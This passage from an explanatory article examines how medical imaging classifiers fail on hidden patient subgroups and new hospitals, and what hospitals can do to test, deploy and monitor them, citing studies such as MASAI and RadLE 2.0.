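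The main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, which doctors treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH's X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
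|---|---|---|
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Patients with a drain already have a diagnosis and treatment. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

An overall AUC conceals this because it averages over the ill patients. If the healthy patients are the same in each comparison, and group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the ill ones,

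$$\text{AUC} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{AUC}_k$$

With 80% and 20%, this gives 0.91. The paper reports 0.87 overall, probably because its figures come from slightly different sets of X-rays, but either number would look good on its own.

The drain is the obvious explanation, but the comparison doesn't prove that the network relied on it. Doctors may leave small collapses undrained, and these are harder to see. The paper also mentions that cases with drains were more numerous and more accurately labelled. Better tests would use X-rays of patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, or images with the drain digitally removed.

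A classifier can do worse on a hidden group of images even when it isn't relying on a shortcut. In the same paper, a network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, but its sensitivity was 91.1% for cervical fractures and 90.0% for fractures a radiologist described as subtle. By these figures, it missed about 12 of 643 fractures. About seven of those were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

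Another network had to decide whether X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands were normal or abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and only 0.76 for worn joints. Hardware made the task easier because it is easy to see and was labeled abnormal, so the 0.98 doesn't measure how well a network finds disease behind the hardware. Only 60% of the worn joints were labeled abnormal, because many had been overlooked.

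Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding hidden groups. A doctor can list and label the groups beforehand, which works only for groups that someone thinks of. A doctor can also look for a pattern in the errors, as with the drains. Or a program can cluster the images by their features and check whether some clusters have more errors than others. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. For the shoulder, arm and hand X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the groups.

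Researchers still treat this as an open problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the patient information hospitals record often doesn't match the groups on which models fail. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that small differences in how a machine takes an X-ray can harm a model's performance without making the image look unfamiliar to a detector that measures feature distances. Clustering can also miss failures, because a network learns to ignore differences that don't help it predict the label, so its features may not separate the images by the property that causes the errors.

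### How often do models do worse elsewhere?

Famous failures are a poor guide to how common failure is. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, searched for every study published between 2015 and April 2021 that had tested such a model on outside data. They found 83 studies covering 86 algorithms, nearly half of them for the chest. Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the full breakdown:

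| Change in AUC on outside data | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 24.4% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 24.4% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 46.5% |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3.5% |
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1.1% |

About half of the algorithms held up on outside data, and a quarter did much worse. Counting even the smallest changes, 70 of the 86 scored lower. If changing hospitals made no difference, chance should have produced about as many rises as falls. Some small drops could also arise because developers pick the version that does best on their own data, but that is unlikely to explain drops of 0.10.

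The actual results may be worse, because teams whose models failed elsewhere may not have published. Only three of the studies collected data prospectively. The reviewers found no study feature associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital can't predict from a published description whether a model will keep its accuracy.

A rise in performance on outside images needs as much scrutiny as a fall. Yu and colleagues warn that it can come from test images leaking into the training data or from an unrepresentative test set. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, mentions an outside collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, a model for childhood pneumonia had AUCs 5 to 11% higher on outside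 images than on its own. The researchers traced this to the labels, because human readers had agreed with one another on more of the outside images, and cases that are clear to people are also easier for the model.

Reviews of particular diseases differ on whether sensitivity is lower when models are tested on outside data. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, pooled sensitivity was 89% in studies that tested models on their own data and 83% in studies that used outside data, while specificity was about the same. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, which covers models that detect age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, reported a sensitivity of 91% in studies that used outside data and 90% in those that didn't. Both reviews compare different models in different studies, so they can't measure how much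 accuracy any one model loses on outside data. The eye review also found no significant difference between desktop and smartphone cameras, but only two of its studies used smartphones, and the confidence interval for their specificity ran from 49% to 97%.

### Shift or lack of skill?

A low score at a new hospital may mean that the images have changed, that the new test is harder, or that the model was always poor. Zech and colleagues' results can distinguish these explanations to some extent, because the team also trained a model for each of two hospitals on that hospital's own images.

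The Mount Sinai model had an AUC of 0.802 at home and 0.717 at the NIH, a drop of 0.085. A model trained at the NIH managed only 0.750 on the same NIH patients. The drop therefore splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.802 - 0.717}_{0.085} = \underbrace{(0.802 - 0.750)}_{0.052} + \underbrace{(0.750 - 0.717)}_{0.033}$$

The 0.052 is the difference between the two models when each is tested on patients from where it was trained. It suggests that pneumonia is harder to identify in the NIH's images, or that the labels there are less reliable. Only the remaining 0.033 comes from having trained elsewhere.

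In the other direction, the simple comparison understates the problem. The NIH model fell from 0.750 at home to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, a drop of 0.055. But a model trained at Mount Sinai reached 0.802 on those patients, so the disadvantage of having trained elsewhere was 0.107. (Part of that may be due to the number of cases, since the NIH's collection had 1,353 X-rays labelled as pneumonia and Mount Sinai's had 14,515.)

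The NIH model did poorly in Indiana mainly because it was already weak at the NIH. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it flagged 82% of the Indiana patients without pneumonia, too many for any hospital to use it. At the NIH, it flagged 75% of the patients without pneumonia, and its AUCs at the two sites (0.750 and 0.725) did not differ significantly.

These specificities are also more favorable than real use would be, because the team chose a new threshold for each test set after seeing the results. A hospital that installs a finished model usually uses a threshold chosen elsewhere. The models' probabilities differed greatly between sites, so such a threshold could have caught far fewer cases or flagged almost everyone.

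The distinction is even harder to draw for a general-purpose vision-language model. If its developer hasn't disclosed the training images, outsiders can't tell which hospitals are missing from them. Low sensitivity for fractures, for example, is then reason enough not to rely on the model, but it isn't evidence that a distribution shift caused the misses.

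## What does safe use in a clinic require?

A hospital that wants to buy a classifier usually can't see the images its developer trained it on, and the published evidence may be limited. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* reports that more of the products sold in Europe now have peer-reviewed studies, but too few of those studies examine whether patients do better. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) adds that most studies test the algorithm without the radiologists who will use it. A hospital therefore has to do some of the checking itself, and can begin by asking the developer where the training images came from.

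### More hospitals and more scanners

Training on images from more than one hospital can help. In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study, the model trained on images from two sites did better in Indiana than the models trained on images from only one, though part of that gain may come from the larger number of images. Their tests with unbalanced data suggest that the benefit also depends on whether the disease is about equally common in the images from each hospital.

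Developers can also label each training image with the scanner it came from. Domain generalisation methods use these labels to favour features that work on every scanner in the training set, in the hope that they will also work on a new one. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a test of six such methods on prostate MRI scans and mammograms. The researchers left one group of images out of training, tested the model on that group, and repeated this for each group. For grading prostate cancer, the best method reached an average AUROC of 0.678 on the left-out images, compared with 0.613 for standard training. The gain is statistically significant, but a model with an AUROC of 0.678 still ranks almost one in three pairs of patients in the wrong order. None of the methods fully closed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar scanners.

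### Building in medical knowledge

Another approach is to restrict a model to the signs that doctors look for. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* with a method called knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks (KnoBo). They argue that ordinary networks have a poor starting point for medical images. Even before any training, a vision transformer's features were 14.7 points better than raw pixels for classifying everyday photographs, but they were worse than raw pixels for X-rays and skin images.

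For chest X-rays, the method works as follows:

1. A language model reads passages from PubMed, a database of medical articles, and turns them into 150 yes-or-no questions about an image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung).
2. A second language model reads the written reports in a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays and notes which findings each report mentions. With these labels, the team trains one small classifier per question.
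3. For a new X-ray, each small classifier gives a probability $p_c$ that the answer to its question $c$ is yes. The score for diagnosis $y$ is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

$$s_y = \sum_c w_{y,c}\,p_c$$

The final step receives only the answers, so it can't respond directly to a metal marker in the corner. It could still learn odd weights from misleading data. To discourage this, a language model states in advance whether a yes should count for a diagnosis ($+1$) or against it ($-1$), and training adds a penalty for departing from that sign:

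$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \text{average of } \big|\tanh(w_{y,c}) - w^{\text{prior}}_{y,c}\big|$$

The function tanh maps any weight into the range from −1 to 1. If a haze in the lung should count as evidence of an infection, a weight of 2 has a penalty of 0.04, while a weight of −0.5 has a penalty of 1.46.

To test the method, the team built ten datasets with a perfect shortcut, five of X-rays and five of skin images. In one, all the positive training X-rays came from patients in one position (standing or lying down) and all the negative ones from patients in the other. The test images reversed the link. A model that used only the shortcut would score 0% on the reversed images, and a model that guessed would score 50%. The team also used ten ordinary datasets without a built-in shortcut.

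| Average accuracy | X-ray, shortcut holds | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, shortcut holds | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, fully retrained | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| The same, only the last layer retrained | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Transformer first trained to answer the questions | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
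| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

KnoBo has the best score on reversed images of both kinds. On X-rays, though, 58.8% is not far above guessing. The average combines about 79% on the tests with sex and race as the shortcut and 38.8% on the test with age, where KnoBo still followed the shortcut more often than not. (A perfect link between disease and age is far stronger than most hospitals would have in their records, although the early COVID-19 collections came close.)

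The transformer in the third row learned from the same medical questions as KnoBo, but its final layer could use any feature. On X-rays it did nearly as well as KnoBo under the reversed shortcut, which suggests that most of the gain there doesn't depend on restricting the model to the questions. On skin images, the restriction made a larger difference.

KnoBo does about as well as the other models on ordinary X-rays, but on ordinary skin images it is six points less accurate than the fully retrained transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of a large collection of skin images with written descriptions. They had GPT-4V, a vision-language model, write captions instead. Because KnoBo needs a large collection of images with descriptions, it is hard to apply to rare conditions.

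The small classifiers could also learn shortcuts. One meant to detect a collapsed lung might instead learn to recognise chest drains, and the weighted sum would include its mistake. But a doctor could see which answer was wrong, which is harder with 1,000 unnamed features. Yang and colleagues still recommend using the models together with medical experts, who don't fail in these ways.

### Testing on the hospital's own patients

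A hospital can test a classifier, however it was trained, on past images from its own scanners before using it on patients. The test also lets the hospital choose a threshold that suits those images. It will usually include enough patients to measure overall performance, but often too few to measure performance in the groups where a hidden failure is likely.

Suppose the records contain 20 patients with a rare condition and the classifier detects 18 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true sensitivities that fit this result reasonably well:

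$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured sensitivity, $n$ is the number of ill patients, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the classifier detects 18 of 20 ill patients, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so it may be missing anywhere from 3% to 30% of such cases. If it detects 180 of 200, the interval runs from 85% to 93%.

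Only patients with the disease count towards $n$. If 10% of patients have the disease and 5% belong to the group of interest, a hospital needs about 4,000 records to find 20 cases in that group.

Published studies can also be too small to compare groups of patients. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in studies of programs that detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. To measure a sensitivity near 90% to within about five points for each sex, a study needs around 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. If 10% of the patients have the disease, the study needs about 2,800 patients in all. One study with that rate had 1,232. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small to compare men and women, even before dividing them by age or race.

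The same review covers 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Most studies (392) described the make-up of their patients by sex, age or race, but only 77, or 14%, gave both the number of patients in at least one such group and the product's performance on it. Those 77 studies covered 52 products, so a buyer of any of the other 200 would find no usable result of this kind. Only eight studies gave usable results by race or ethnicity. Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies reported subgroups more often, or that funding by the manufacturer made a difference. (One author did the searching and selection, with a cut-off in November 2024, so the review may have missed some studies.)

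Without subgroup results, an overall score leaves room for very poor performance on a small group. In the worst case, all the missed patients belong to that group. If the group makes up a share $x$ of the ill patients, its lowest possible sensitivity is

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S_{\text{overall}}}{x}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. An overall sensitivity of 84% is compatible with 66% in a group that makes up 47% of the cases. For a group that makes up 14%, it is compatible with 0%. Walston and colleagues use each group's share of all patients for $x$, which is an approximation. The formula gives a limit, and real differences are probably much smaller. They do occur, however. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of 27 studies, found lower sensitivity for minority patients in some settings.

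Sex, age and race are only some of the groups that matter. The pneumothorax network in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study did badly on patients without a chest drain, and a table of results by sex and age might not have revealed this. A hospital would want separate results for portable machines, each scanner model and patients with implants, but few hospitals have enough cases for all of these. Walston and colleagues suggest that researchers whose local records lack the necessary details also run the product on a shared benchmark with enough patients in each group. This can reveal a weakness in the product but can't replace a test with the local scanners.

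### When the program rejects the image

After installation, a program can check each incoming image before trying to classify it. The simplest check is for quality, but refusing bad images can cause problems of its own, as Google Health's trial of a program that detects diabetic eye disease showed.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a program to assess photographs of patients' retinas. Before the program arrived, nurses emailed the photographs to an eye specialist, who typically replied within one to two weeks. The program could give a result during the visit, but its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain standard. According to MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google's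 medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images.

In the clinics where Beede and colleagues worked, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed healthy eyes and the extra trips were unnecessary. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing pictures. The internet connection was sometimes slow too, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

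Refusals can also cause missed disease. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The program rejects a fifth of the images, whether or not the patient is ill, and detects 90% of the cases it assesses. It therefore misses 4 of the 40 ill patients it assesses. The other 10 ill patients are sent to a specialist, and if 40% of them never go, 4 more cases are missed. The program's published sensitivity would still be 90%, because it leaves out the patients who received no answer.

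Rejection rates depend heavily on where the pictures come from. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports rates of 8% to 39% in a Thai study. In the United States, MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that photographs from nine primary care practices were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. Screening programs are most useful in primary care, since patients at an eye clinic already have access to a specialist. A hospital should therefore count rejected images in its local test and decide beforehand who will read them, and how soon.

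A quality check also can't replace a check for unusual content, because a sharp image can still show ink around a mole or a metal implant in a patient's X-ray. Scores such as confidence and feature distance can catch some of these cases, but they are far from perfect.

### Referral to a radiologist

A program can decline to answer because it is unsure of the diagnosis, rather than because the image is poor. The RadLE 2.0 benchmark (2026) tests how well general-purpose vision-language models do this. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India ran 16 models on 200 radiology cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists.

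The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which a model gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

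Both scores are well below the maximum because the cases are hard and wrong answers lose points. The strongest models, led by Gemini 3 Pro, were close to the radiologists in accuracy, so much of the radiologists' lead must come from knowing when to be sure. According to the paper, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. Open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

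Accuracy has risen quickly. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version of the test, on which the best model got about 30% of the cases right. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for fully qualified radiologists.

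A good RadLE 2.0 score would still not make a model safe to use alone. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and the model has a probability $p$ of being right. Answering is better than declining on average only if

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, as in the benchmark's rule for confident answers, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong diagnosis does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The right cut-off depends on the disease, and a hospital has to choose it.

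Asking a second model may not help much, because models can fail on the same cases, which makes their agreement weak evidence that the answer is right. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested leading vision-language models on 32 difficult cases from real patients, mostly involving bones, joints and muscles. Every model got the same third of the cases wrong, and all of them answered confidently. They also tended to follow a misleading patient history even when the X-ray contradicted it. The set is small and deliberately hard, so these results don't show how often models fail on everyday cases.

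#### Will the radiologist notice the mistake?

Referring a case to a person works only if that person judges the image independently. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest-imaging study in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital looked at how readers used a language model's suggested diagnoses and reasons. Good reasons made readers more likely to accept correct advice, but could also lead them to rely on wrong advice. The team suggests that expertise may protect against persuasive mistakes. If so, a program may be most dangerous at night, when it seems helpful to an inexperienced doctor and no expert is there to disagree.

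Relying on a program may also weaken the skills a doctor needs to catch its mistakes. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. Hospitals still have reason to check how well their doctors perform without the program, especially if they expect those doctors to take over its hardest cases.

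### Breast screening in Sweden

Programs and people can also work well together. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public breast-screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The program gave each one a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

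HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The other figures in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

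| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Sensitivity also rose from 60% to 71.1% for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see.

The difference in interval cancers was about 11 cases, with roughly 53,000 women in each group. The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI was worse by more than a set margin. It showed that the rate was not, but it did not show that the rate was lower.

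The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, since sensitivity here is the number found divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%$$

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening round might have caught some of the extra cancers, and others may never have caused harm. The position paper points out that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit.

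Mammography also suits a classifier unusually well. Staff use the same views and positions for each woman, so the images have little of the variation in pose, covering and background that causes trouble elsewhere. That probably helped, but MASAI didn't compare standard images with unusual ones, so we can't tell how much. Its result also doesn't support removing the radiologist. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian proposal to have radiologists read only the examinations that a program scores as high-risk. On 30,724 past examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Nobody has yet tried the arrangement on women awaiting a result.

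### After installation

A program that passes its local test may do worse after the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. The hospital may not find out for years, because it can take that long to learn which answers were wrong. By Gommers and colleagues' definition, a cancer missed at screening may not count as an interval cancer until two years later.

In the meantime, a hospital can watch the share of patients the program flags. If a share $\pi$ of patients has the disease,

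$$\text{share flagged} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had a collapsed lung, a sensitivity and specificity of 90% led to 140 flags. If a new scanner lowers the specificity to 80%, the number rises to 235, and staff will notice. If it lowers the sensitivity to 60% instead, the number falls only to 125. Chance alone changes the count by about 11 in a typical batch of 1,000, so staff could easily overlook the drop, even though the program now misses 20 ill patients instead of 5. This problem is worse for rarer diseases. In breast screening, losing a third of the detected cancers would remove about two flags per 1,000 women.

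The flag rate is therefore more useful for detecting a rise in false positives than a rise in missed disease. To detect missed disease sooner, a hospital can have radiologists read a random sample of unflagged images without seeing the program's answer. They would have to read many images to find a few missed cases, since in the example only about two in every 100 unflagged patients are ill, even when the program is impaired. A hospital can also follow patients whose later scans or laboratory tests settle the diagnosis within days, though these patients may not be typical.

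Software updates are easier to check, because a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored images with known diagnoses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did this with mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same (45.0% and 44.5%), so the update mainly changed the scores of cancers that radiologists had already found. After such an update, a hospital that uses a score of 10 to decide who gets a second reading, as in MASAI, would need to check how many women now get one.

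Under US law, a manufacturer can seek Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorisation for updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need one. An update may therefore reach a hospital without a new FDA review, which is another reason to keep a set of stored test images.

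In the European Union, software that helps diagnose disease needs a CE mark under the medical device rules. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including requirements for training data and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that a new law had moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws. Most diagnostic software is in the second group.

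Walston and colleagues point out that neither FDA approval nor a CE mark means a product is safe for every group of patients. Manufacturers don't have to publish the evidence they submit, but a hospital can ask for it before buying, along with results for its own scanner models and the share of images the program rejected.
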